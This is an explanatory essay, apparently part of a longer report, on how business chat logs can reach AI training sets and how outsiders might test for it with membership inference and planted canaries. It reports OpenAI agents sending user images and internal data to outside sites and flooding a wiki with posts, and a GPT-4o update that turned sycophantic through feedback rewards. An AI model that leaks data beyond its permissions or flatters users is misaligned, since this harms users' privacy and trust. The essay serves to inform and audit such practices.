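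None of this retention gives the provider permission to train on the data. Anthropic's clause on Covered Models allows it to store data and review it for safety, but the ban on training in its commercial terms still applies. With zero retention, the text should no longer exist by the time anyone assembles a training set, whereas with 30-day retention it does exist and A depends on the provider to keep it out. Even zero retention might no longer be enough if providers adopt continual learning, because, as Dinneen and Vagle point out, a model could then learn from an exchange without anyone storing it.

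### What backs the promises

A provider that secretly trained on A's logs would be breaking its contract, but the financial penalty could be small. Anthropic limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has the same limit, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, another summary written by a model, indicates that it remains in the current version. If A pays $500 a month, it could normally recover at most $6,000. OpenAI's limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so training on A's content deliberately could cost OpenAI much more than doing so by accident. Anthropic makes no such exception, although it caps its liability only as far as the law allows. For consumers, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms* puts the cap at $100 or six months' payments, whichever is higher.

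A would also have to discover the breach. As Dinneen and Vagle observe, only the provider knows exactly what went into training, so customers have to rely on whistleblowers or infer what happened from the model's behaviour. Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions, so customers can't easily pool their evidence. B is in a weaker position than A, because the provider made its promise about A's logs to A, and OpenAI's agreement expressly gives third parties no rights. B's own contract protects what B sends to the provider, but it doesn't promise that B's model will be free of A's influence.

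Consumer-protection law can lead to stronger remedies than a contract claim. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos, after accusing the company of misleading those users. A provider that had to withdraw a leading model would lose far more than a year of one customer's fees. Dinneen and Vagle doubt that a judge in a trade-secrets case would order the deletion of a whole model, because that would be so disproportionate. A regulator would also need more evidence than a customer's suspicion before it could act.

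Reputation may be the strongest of these incentives. Providers sell to banks, hospitals and law firms, which could leave if they learned their data had been used to train a model their competitors use. The practice would also be difficult to keep secret, because any engineer who worked on the data pipeline could report it. Providers also have large amounts of consumer data that they may use openly, which reduces the temptation to break a promise to businesses.

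Dinneen and Vagle think this restraint could weaken. Business data can teach a model skills that casual conversations don't, such as how a law firm prepares a case, and a provider could use those skills to compete with its own customers. If one provider's model became much better than the rest, customers might have to accept worse terms to use it. They see the restriction on Fable 5 as an early sign that a leading model gives its provider power to change retention terms. Anthropic's later concession to eligible customers suggests that large buyers still have some bargaining power. Anthropic developed the new safeguards with more than 100 customers.

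These incentives mainly discourage deliberate training. They do less to prevent mistakes, such as an engineer pointing a data pipeline at the wrong logs, and a provider might never notice the error.

Independent audits could help with both mistakes and dishonesty, but the usual ones examine other things. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks controls the company has described, such as who can access customer data and how the company responds to a breach. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 2 report tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires documented processes for handling risk and data, including records of where data came from. An auditor checks whether the company has these processes and follows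 them.

The security measures that providers describe are also meant mostly to stop intruders. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists layered controls across its networks and a team on call around the clock for security incidents. Communication through training data doesn't require an intruder, because the people who assemble that data may be authorized to access the system.

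An audit could still produce relevant evidence. If a provider listed excluding business logs from training as one of its controls, a SOC 2 auditor might inspect the filter and test whether it had worked on a sample of accounts. This would make an accidental leak less likely, though a sample could miss a single misconfigured project or data derived from the logs. OpenAI's agreement describes its audits as covering security policies, procedures and controls for its business services. Customers can request the latest report once a year but must keep it confidential. After reading it, A and B might still not know whether a particular training run had used A's logs, because neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 requires the auditor to trace what went into that run.

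## How a conversation becomes training data

Suppose A's sales analyst has left training switched on in her personal ChatGPT account. She pastes in the pricing agent's reasoning about price wars, asks whether 95 euros is too high, and gives the answer a thumbs-up. Before the chat can affect any model's weights, OpenAI has to pick it from a very large pool of chats, remove identifying details, possibly have someone rate it, and find a use for it.

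### From stored chat to training set

The rules on which conversations are eligible for training are fairly public, but the amounts of data used are not. According to OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company builds its models from public internet content, data from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It doesn't disclose how much comes from users. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of what AI developers disclose, gives OpenAI one point out of 20 on training data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can block it. The company got no points on which products supply usage data, where its synthetic data comes from, how it processes data, or whether any outside organisation can see the training set. These scores are based mainly on the documentation of two 2025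 models, o3 and o4-mini, but the help page adds little detail on these points.

The help page also doesn't explain how OpenAI chooses among eligible chats, and B can't estimate the odds that the analyst's chat will be chosen without knowing the method. If OpenAI sampled one chat in 10,000 at random, it would almost certainly miss hers, but if 100,000 analysts had similar chats, it would pick about ten of them. A filter that favoured chats with a thumbs-up, or chats about business decisions, would make hers more likely to be chosen.

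The next step is de-identification. According to a privacy guide by OpenAI (2025), the company separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts before using them, so that nothing links the training data to individuals. A tool called Privacy Filter, which OpenAI built with its own language models, then masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. It is meant to preserve enough context for the text to stay useful. The advice to hold at 95 euros contains no personal details, so the filter would leave it unchanged.

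OpenAI keeps training data for as long as is "reasonably necessary" and reviews this periodically, but it doesn't state a time limit. It could therefore train several models on the same chat.

### Who rates the answers

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, under a programme called Project Lily. Cox (2026) revealed the details in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media that drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor reads a de-identified conversation, summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of ChatGPT's answer and rates each from one to seven.

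The contractors mark answers down for flattery, emojis, a patronising tone and claims to personal experience. They flag obvious mistakes but otherwise don't grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Suppose one answer to the analyst recommends keeping the price at 95 euros in clear, restrained prose, while another recommends cutting it and opens with a compliment. A contractor following the guidelines would rate the first higher because of its style. A model trained on many such ratings could also pick up the pricing advice, even though nobody judged whether it was good.

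The conversations can come with a "user memories summary", which describes the user's past questions and interests and may include a location. If the analyst once told ChatGPT about A's profit margins, that information could accompany a later chat that never mentions them. OpenAI also acknowledged to 404 Media that Privacy Filter can miss unusual identifying information, particularly in short conversations.

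The leaked documents don't identify the model that OpenAI is training with these ratings, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. One contractor told 404 Media that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. So two identical answers could get different scores a few weeks apart. Anthropic confirmed that people also review conversations to improve its models, but only if the user has the training setting on, and after removing account identifiers such as email addresses.

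When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company didn't answer directly. It later pointed to a page on its website that mentions human review to "improve model performance". A user could have read that page without learning that contractors might score several new answers to her question, or that they might also see a summary of her other chats.

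### What the chat can turn into

OpenAI can use a chat in several ways, whether or not it has been rated. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal answers from humans or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with scores from several sources. The scores reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that OpenAI also uses de-identified consumer data to evaluate models.

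| Possible use | How it works | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | The new model learns to reproduce the answer | Humans and existing models write the examples; whether any come from users' chats is not public |
| Reinforcement-learning task | The chat supplies a prompt, and training favours the new model's higher-scoring answers | The general method, but not where the prompts come from |
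| Reward-model input | Ratings teach a model to score other answers | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data served as a reward signal in April 2025; its weight is not public |
| Seed for synthetic data | A model writes new prompts or examples based on the chat | OpenAI uses "information and our models" for this, without specifying the information |
| Evaluation item | The chat helps to test candidate models | OpenAI evaluates models on some consumer data; the test sets are not public |

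Fine-tuning on the original answer has to preserve at least some of its wording, but the other training uses can discard every sentence and still let the answer influence the model.

Consider the reward model. A common method is to show raters two answers, u and v, and to fit scores r so that

$$P(u \text{ preferred to } v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(u)-r(v))}}$$

If raters prefer "hold at 95" to "cut to 80" about 73% of the time, the fitted scores differ by 1. Over many examples, the reward model may learn to give cautious pricing higher scores in general, including for hotel rooms or bicycles, without needing to retain the original sentence.

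Reinforcement learning can then strengthen that preference. Many versions reward high scores but penalise the new model for moving too far from the old one. With β as the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy under this objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(u)}{\pi(v)} = \frac{\pi_0(u)}{\pi_0(v)}\,e^{(r(u)-r(v))/\beta}$$

where π₀ gives the old model's probabilities and π the new model's. Suppose the old model gave the two pieces of advice equally often. With a score difference of 1 and β at 0.5, the new odds are about 7.4 to 1. Considering only these two answers, a 73% preference among raters has become an 88% habit in the model. Real training stops short of the ideal solution and mixes many signals, and OpenAI hasn't published its own formula, but a modest preference in the data doesn't have to stay modest.

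Synthetic data could hide the origin even better. A model that reads the analyst's chat might write 50 practice problems about rival bakeries or ferry companies, with sample answers that show the same reluctance to undercut a rival. None would mention coffee machines, 95 euros or A, so someone searching the training set for A's sentence would find nothing.

An evaluation item need not affect training. If OpenAI uses it to choose between two finished models, the choice can convey at most one bit about A's chat. A choice among eight models can convey at most three bits.

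### The full loop in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described one case in which deployment data probably helped change how a widely used model behaved. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

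The loop ran like this:

1. ChatGPT users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down under answers.
2. OpenAI turned those clicks into an additional reward signal.
3. Reinforcement learning made answers that scored well on the combined signals more likely.
4. OpenAI deployed the new weights, and other users got more agreeable answers.

According to OpenAI, the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training maximises

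$$R = (1-\lambda)R_0 + \lambda F$$

where R₀ is the old reward, F is the reward from user feedback, and λ is the share of the total that feedback gets. Say R₀ favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.2, while F favours the flattering one by 0.6. The flattering answer wins as soon as 0.6λ exceeds 0.2(1−λ), which happens when λ is above 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they show that a new signal can reverse the model's preference even though the old signal still contributes most of the reward.

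The evidence for the feedback's role is OpenAI's own judgement, which it called an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the feedback signal. Its use of user feedback wasn't limited to this update, however. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as part of how it teaches models, and admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

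User data also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. Even if OpenAI had trained the model without any feedback, these users' reactions would have affected which weights everyone else received.

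The case doesn't show that one customer can steer a model, because the effect depended on clicks from a large number of people, many of whom preferred flattery. Likewise, the analyst's thumbs-up on pricing advice would hardly matter alone, but thousands of sellers might approve when ChatGPT tells them they needn't cut their prices.

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It caught the change within days because the change was obvious and appeared in millions of ordinary chats. A small shift in pricing advice could easily go unnoticed for longer. Outsiders learned about the new reward signal only from the explanation OpenAI published afterwards. The company hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had too little information.

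### The 53 images and their missing owners

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. The agents had posted the images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links, and all of them came from users who hadn't opted out of training. Most of the data the agents sent out didn't come from users, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. The leaks happened before OpenAI tightened the security of its research environment in August, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* (2026).

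OpenAI had already de-identified the images by removing the account details and running the data through a version of Privacy Filter, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. The company told reporters that "our technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with the people who had supplied them, so it couldn't notify those people, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users*.

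OpenAI knew that the images came from users but declined to explain how it knew. It may, for example, have known which dataset the agents took them from. In that case, it could trace an image to a type of source but not to a person.

Removing account links protects privacy but weakens provenance, the record of a training example's origin and later changes. An employee, a contractor or a thief would find it harder to discover who wrote a chat, but the provider would also find it harder to discover whose data it trained on. If A asked OpenAI for a list of everything in the training set that came from A's staff, OpenAI couldn't compile one by looking up their accounts.

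De-identifying data can remove the record of where it came from without fully protecting the person in it. Constantin notes that three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters de-identified data may still contain personal details. A photograph, for example, can still show a face or a street sign after the provider removes every account number.

If A supplied the exact sentence about price wars, OpenAI could search the training set for it. But the search would miss the analyst's rating, a contractor's summary and any synthetic examples based on the chat. OpenAI could make tracing easier by keeping a sealed table that links each training record to an account. But it would then hold the link that it tells users it has removed, and a leak or court order could expose that link.

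A business customer can get better evidence, because the provider can check which account a record came from before it removes the account details. A log showing that the filter rejected every record from A's API account would be useful, even if nobody could trace records afterwards. The log wouldn't cover the analyst's personal account, which OpenAI may have no reason to associate with A. Even a provider with perfect account records could therefore honestly report that nothing had come from A when A's sentence was in the training set.

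### Routes that no account setting closes

Text can also reach a training set from the public web instead of the provider's logs. OpenAI may train on public web pages, forum posts and blogs collected by its crawler, GPTBot. Website owners can block GPTBot with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers should avoid. But if A's agent answers a customer's question on a marketplace, the marketplace controls that file, not A. Even if the marketplace blocks GPTBot, someone can copy the answer to a site that doesn't.

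Agents can leave a lot of text online without their owners noticing. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Somebody had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. A web crawler could have copied such posts, although their presence online isn't evidence that a provider trained on them.

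Sharing a chat can have a similar effect. The Insider reports that Google indexed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and that OpenAI then switched off the feature responsible. If the analyst had shared her chat this way, opting out of training in her account wouldn't have stopped a crawler from collecting the public copy. Turning off the feature wouldn't have removed copies that others had already made.

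The hardest route to close runs through earlier models. OpenAI increasingly uses its models to generate training data for their successors. Write W₁ for a model that trained on the analyst's chat, D₂ for a dataset it helped to write, and W₂ for the next model:

$$X \rightarrow D_1 \rightarrow W_1 \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow W_2$$

Even if OpenAI deleted the chat and the analyst opted out before anyone assembled D₂, some of the chat's influence might still reach W₂ through text that W₁ generated. That influence will often fade over successive models, but it may not disappear, especially if the later model starts from the earlier one's weights, because hidden traits transfer best in that case.

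OpenAI presents synthetic data partly as a privacy measure, and it can be one, since practice problems written by a model need not contain personal details such as phone numbers. But synthetic data also makes provenance harder to trace. A record showing that W₁ wrote an example is accurate, but it leaves out the people whose data shaped W₁.

This can also happen between providers. If A's provider publishes text from its models, or customers post that text online, another provider may train on it. B's agent could then pick up some of A's influence through a provider A never had a contract with. A's account settings don't apply to that provider, and neither provider has a complete record of how the text travelled.

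### Learning without a stored dataset

Every route so far involves a dataset, even if nobody can say exactly whose data is in it. Continual learning wouldn't need a stored dataset. After A's agent has asked for a price and received an answer, some measure of success, such as the day's profit, could produce a small update to the weights:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t; x_t)$$

Here x_t is the exchange and its outcome, L measures how poorly the model did, ∇L is how L changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Even if the provider deleted x_t right after the update, its effect would remain in the weights, and B's agent could encounter that effect on its next request if it ran on the same model.

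In August 2026, Dinneen and Vagle described learning from each conversation as it happens as an emerging method that providers might soon be able to use. They say providers currently use separate training runs to produce numbered versions, whose weights stay relatively fixed after release. Outsiders can mistake frequent updates for this kind of learning. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, but each involved new post-training.

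Continual learning would weaken promises about retention much more than promises about training. A provider that agreed not to train on A's content would break that agreement with the first update on it, whether or not it stored the text. But if the provider had promised only not to retain the text, it could learn from an exchange, discard it and claim to have retained nothing. OpenAI already maintains that its models don't store copies of their training data, which would support such a claim. A customer with zero data retention would therefore need a separate promise that its traffic never updates weights that other customers use.

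An auditor would find that promise difficult to check because there would be no training set to search. The provider could list the accounts that contributed to each update without keeping their text. If the list were made automatically and nobody could alter it, the absence of A's account would be evidence that A's API traffic hadn't directly changed the weights behind B's agent.

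## Testing from outside whether a text was trained on

A and B can't inspect the provider's account records, but they can query its models. If a new model gives A's sentence about price wars a higher probability than it otherwise would, the provider may have trained on that sentence. Researchers call this test membership inference, because it is used to infer whether a text was a member of the training set.

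Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested whether an outsider could tell if a model had trained on a given input. They used classification models trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's, and trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions differed between inputs it had trained on and inputs it hadn't. Some of the commercial models were vulnerable, which mattered because one of the datasets consisted of hospital discharge records.

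### How membership inference works

For a language model, the usual starting point is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. For a text x with T tokens, the average loss per token is

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A simple test then has four steps.

1. The tester computes the new model's loss on A's sentence.
2. She computes the loss of a reference model that didn't train on the sentence, and subtracts the new model's loss from it. A cliché has a low loss under almost any model, so the difference is more informative than the loss alone.
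3. She flags the sentence if the difference is above a threshold.
4. She runs the same test on texts whose status she already knows, and reports how often it is right and wrong.

The true positive rate is the share of trained-on texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold for flagging lowers both. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trained-on text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

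More powerful tests use many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. The tester looks at how the loss varies within each group and computes a likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell(x) \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\ell(x) \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

Λ is 3 if the new model's loss on A's sentence is three times as common among models that trained on the sentence as among models that didn't. The test flags the sentence when Λ is above a threshold.

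### Early successes that came from dates

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such tests barely beat random guessing in most settings, although several groups had reported by early 2024 that they worked well on large language models. The team tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They gave two reasons for the poor results: the models were trained on a very large amount of text with only a few passes over it, and texts inside and outside the training data overlap so much that the line between them is blurry.

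The earlier results looked better because of how researchers had chosen their non-members. They often used texts written before a model was trained as members and texts written afterwards as non-members, so a test could succeed by detecting references to later events in the second group. In *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined six datasets assembled after the models' release. Using a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, they found strong differences between members and non-members in all six.

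A difference in subject can mislead a test just as badly. In *WildTrace* (2026), Zhang, Liu and Wei ran a loss-based test on general questions and coding questions, none of which the model had trained on, and the test separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.908. They also list *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) among recent papers that still separate members from non-members by date.

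If A compared its coffee-machine logs with newspaper articles, it could easily get a high score even from a model that had never trained on the logs.

### What stronger tests can detect

The tests that Duan and colleagues evaluated might have failed only because they were too weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each reference model on a random half of a pool of web texts, so every text was in the training data of some models but not others. With 128 reference models, their likelihood-ratio test clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data.

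Repetition made training texts easier to detect. The test scored 0.744 instead of 0.620 on one model when that model trained twice on half the data. But even the strongest results contained many mistakes. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently identified as part of one model's training set, 287 were not in it.

Banaei and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm got closer to the ideal comparison. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), they repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its order. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's own run provided a nearly identical model that had trained on none of the inserted documents.

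Their main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that the winners' side saw once. Training on a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average compared with its partner. The effect was clear across thousands of documents but did not reliably show whether any one of them had been trained on. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of non-members, the test caught only 3.8% of members. If one document in 500 had been a member, more than 99% of flagged documents would have been false alarms. The best variants of the test caught about half of the members among short, formulaic posts from the question site Stack Exchange, using a threshold set for that kind of text.

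Testing a collection of texts is far easier than testing a single text. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that membership inference works on language models only when it tests many documents at once. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted halves. They needed 87 when they used a more realistic reference, the published checkpoint from before that training stage. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually can't download an earlier checkpoint.

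Even a good reference doesn't fully isolate one customer's text. The model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that nobody had inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. This side effect was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. When the researchers compared 13 such papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had similarly warned in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag texts that merely resemble training data, so a company accused of misusing data could discredit the test in court.

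For A, this means that a model trained on other retailers' pricing logs could make A's own logs look familiar.

### Conversations, rewards and models that return only text

Most of these experiments concern pretraining or a stage soon after it, but providers may well use customers' conversations in post-training. Zhang, Liu and Wei post-trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on more than 2.5 million examples in three stages and held out some examples as non-members. The best of 12 tests had an average AUC of 0.529. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested finished OLMo 2 models on examples from their real training data, including conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with chatbots.

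The table shows AUCs by stage. The first column of results is for the best overall method on general questions, and the second is an average over the more effective methods.

| Post-training stage | Zhang, Liu and Wei | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.62 | 0.62 (WildChat conversations) |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.54 | 0.50 (pairs based on WildChat) |
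| Reinforcement learning | 0.47 | 0.90 (school maths problems) |

We can infer little about pricing chats from the high figure for maths. Shi and colleagues found that problems from purpose-built maths datasets were easy to detect at more than one stage, whereas maths discussions from the web were not. The WildChat figures are closer to the case of A's sales analyst. If the provider had used her chat as an example answer, a test with an AUC of 0.62 would rank it above a similar unused chat 62% of the time. If her chat had gone into a pair of better and worse answers, the test would do no better than chance.

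Small training runs leave stronger traces. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable to membership inference than large pretrained ones. That vulnerability can disappear as the fine-tuning set grows. A test without a reference model averaged 0.80 when Zhang, Liu and Wei fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, but 0.50 when they used 100,000. A good result on a small laboratory model is therefore weak evidence that a test would work on a provider's training run.

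Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty because it rewards answers that the model writes itself, whereas fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the example answer. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on 640 maths prompts. Its accuracy on the 64 training prompts selected for the test rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on 64 held-back problems fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. Despite this difference, tests based on the probability of the reference answer had little to detect.

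Some researchers look for changes in behaviour instead. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a test based on how a model responds to a prompt, but the test needs access to the model's internals. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a model's answers to the same question are. When Zhang, Liu and Wei tried this on their own reinforcement-learning model, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 across four kinds of task.

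Many commercial models also return text without the token probabilities that most tests require. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates the missing probabilities from text that the model generates. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes a test that uses only the model's most likely next token. The tester steps through a solution and counts the tokens that the target model predicts correctly and all the reference models miss. She still needs suitable reference models and must know the problem and its answer.

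An outsider also can't simply ask the model to recite the text. Among the texts that Hayes and colleagues' test correctly identified as training data, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of the model producing it.

### Why ordinary tests cannot prove training

Suppose A overcomes all these problems, and its test flags the sentence about price wars. To accuse the provider, A would need to know how often the test flags a sentence that a model hasn't trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that A can't find this out.

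The false positive rate that matters here is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[\text{the test flags } x\big]$$

Measuring the test's false positive rate would mean removing A's sentence x from the training set D, training a model f on the rest, and repeating this many times. The rate is the share of these models for which the test still flags the sentence. A has neither the rest of D nor the money to train the models.

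Running the test on other texts doesn't measure its false positive rate for A's sentence. Suppose half of all models trained without A's sentence would still give it a low loss, but none would give a low loss to the other texts A tries. A would see no false positives and conclude that the test was almost perfect, even though the false positive rate for its own sentence was 50%.

Zhang, Das and colleagues consider three ways of choosing comparison texts, and reject each.

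- Texts written after the model's cut-off date differ from the target in subject and style, as Meeus and colleagues found.
- Texts from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike, but the test then covers only recent data. The provider may have collected that kind of text months earlier, and stated cut-off dates can be wrong.
- Unpublished drafts can be very similar to the published text, but publication changes what other people write.

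They use Harry Potter to illustrate the last problem. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and had nearly called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never been trained on the books would still assign the real name a higher probability, because its training data would have included reviews and fan pages. Similarly, A could compare the probabilities a model assigns to the price it posted and to one it had considered and rejected. But B's logs might contain the posted price, so training on B's logs alone could also produce a model that assigns that price a higher probability.

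The impossibility comes from secrecy and cost. Banaei and colleagues could estimate false positive rates for an open model. A second training run with the same data in a different order was nearly as good a reference as their twin. A can't make that comparison when the training set is secret. An ordinary test might still give A a reason to investigate, but the provider could plausibly reply that the model would have behaved the same way without A's sentence.

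### A canary drawn from a million strings

A can avoid the problem with a random code like the product code in the coffee-machine example, planted before the provider collects the text. Researchers call such a code a canary. Here is how A could use one:

1. A draws a six-digit code at random from the million possibilities and deposits a dated, sealed copy with a notary, so that nobody can later accuse it of picking a convenient code.
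2. Its agent writes the code into its logs, for example as an internal stock reference. A never publishes it.
3. When the provider releases a new model, A computes the model's loss on the same sentence with each of the million codes.
4. A ranks the codes from lowest loss to highest and finds the rank r of its own. It counts ties against itself.

The p-value is the probability of a rank at least this good if training had nothing to do with A's code. With N possible codes,

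$$p = \Pr(\text{rank} \le r) \le \frac{r}{N}$$

If A's code ranks 40th, p is at most 40 in a million, or 0.00004. If it ranks 300,000th, p is 0.3 and A has no evidence that the code was trained on.

The test doesn't need a second model. Even if the provider's model favors some numbers over others, only 40 codes can rank in its top 40. If the model is independent of A's draw, the chance that A drew one of those 40 is 40 in a million. That probability comes from A's draw, which A controls, rather than from how the provider's training might have turned out.

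A can save effort by comparing its code with only 9,999 random alternatives, but the smallest possible p-value is then 1 in 10,000. If the model returns only text, A can ask it to complete the stock reference. If the right code is among the model's first ten different guesses, p is at most 10 in a million. If A repeats the test on 20 releases, it should divide its significance threshold by 20, since each release is another opportunity to get a low p-value by chance.

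The bound fails if the code could reach the model's answers without passing through training, so A has to switch off web search and any memory feature during the test. It should also use separate codes for its API account, the analyst's personal account and its website. A hit on the API code would suggest that the provider had broken its promise to business customers, while a hit on the website code would suggest that a crawler had collected it.

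Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text. One is a statistical watermark, a hidden pattern in the text's word choice that later appears in the model's writing. Researchers have detected such a pattern when as little as 5% of the training text carried it, but one customer's logs would make up far less than 5% of a provider's data. The other is getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, which is convincing when it works.

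### Why finding nothing proves little

A canary gives A control over false positives but not over missed detections. The provider may train on only a small sample of eligible conversations. If it picks each one with probability q, and A plants n conversations, the chance that it picks at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Outsiders don't know the real sampling rate, q, but suppose for illustration that it is 0.1%. If A plants 100 conversations, the chance that at least one is sampled is about 9.5%. A would need to plant about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. If q were 0.01%, 3,000 conversations would give only about a 26% chance.

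A null result from the smaller test should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider samples 0.1% of A's conversations and a 50% chance that it uses none. Even if the test could detect every selected canary, finding nothing after planting 100 would lower B's estimate of the chance of sampling only to about 47.5%.

Real tests often miss a text that the model has seen only once. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the test caught 6% of the scientific papers the model had seen once, 14% of those seen twice, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times, again with a 1% false positive rate. If a provider samples 0.1% of conversations, A would have to plant about 13,000 for a 95% chance that the provider picks at least eight. These detection rates may also be too high for a six-digit code in a chat, which is much shorter than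 a scientific paper.

The provider's data processing can then remove the canary while preserving other things that A's agent wrote.

Deduplication would affect A's repeated code first. Reducing eight near-identical conversations to one would move A from the favourable end of those detection rates to the unfavourable end. The remaining copy could still influence the model, and A's ordinary remarks about price wars might all survive because they vary from day to day.

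Filtering can remove the code and leave the advice around it, because a random string looks like noise or an account number. A could instead hide its randomness in normal language. Each morning its agent could write two equally sensible versions of its reasoning, and a coin toss would decide which one A sends to the provider and which one it keeps offline. If the provider never trains on A's text, its model should be no more likely to favour the versions A sent than the ones it kept. The experiment with 13 pairs worked in much the same way, but its model had trained on every chosen document. If the provider selected only one in 1,000 of the versions A sent, the average signal would be 1,000 times weaker, and the number of pairs needed would grow by the square of that factor, to roughly 12 million.

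Rewriting a text weakens the trace even when the content stays the same. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on the source files of some papers and then scored the text extracted from the PDFs, the effect was only about a third as large, with wide uncertainty. Synthetic practice problems based on A's logs probably wouldn't contain the stock reference.

A reward model can pass on the analyst's preference for cautious pricing even if the new model is never trained to reproduce her conversation or the code in it.

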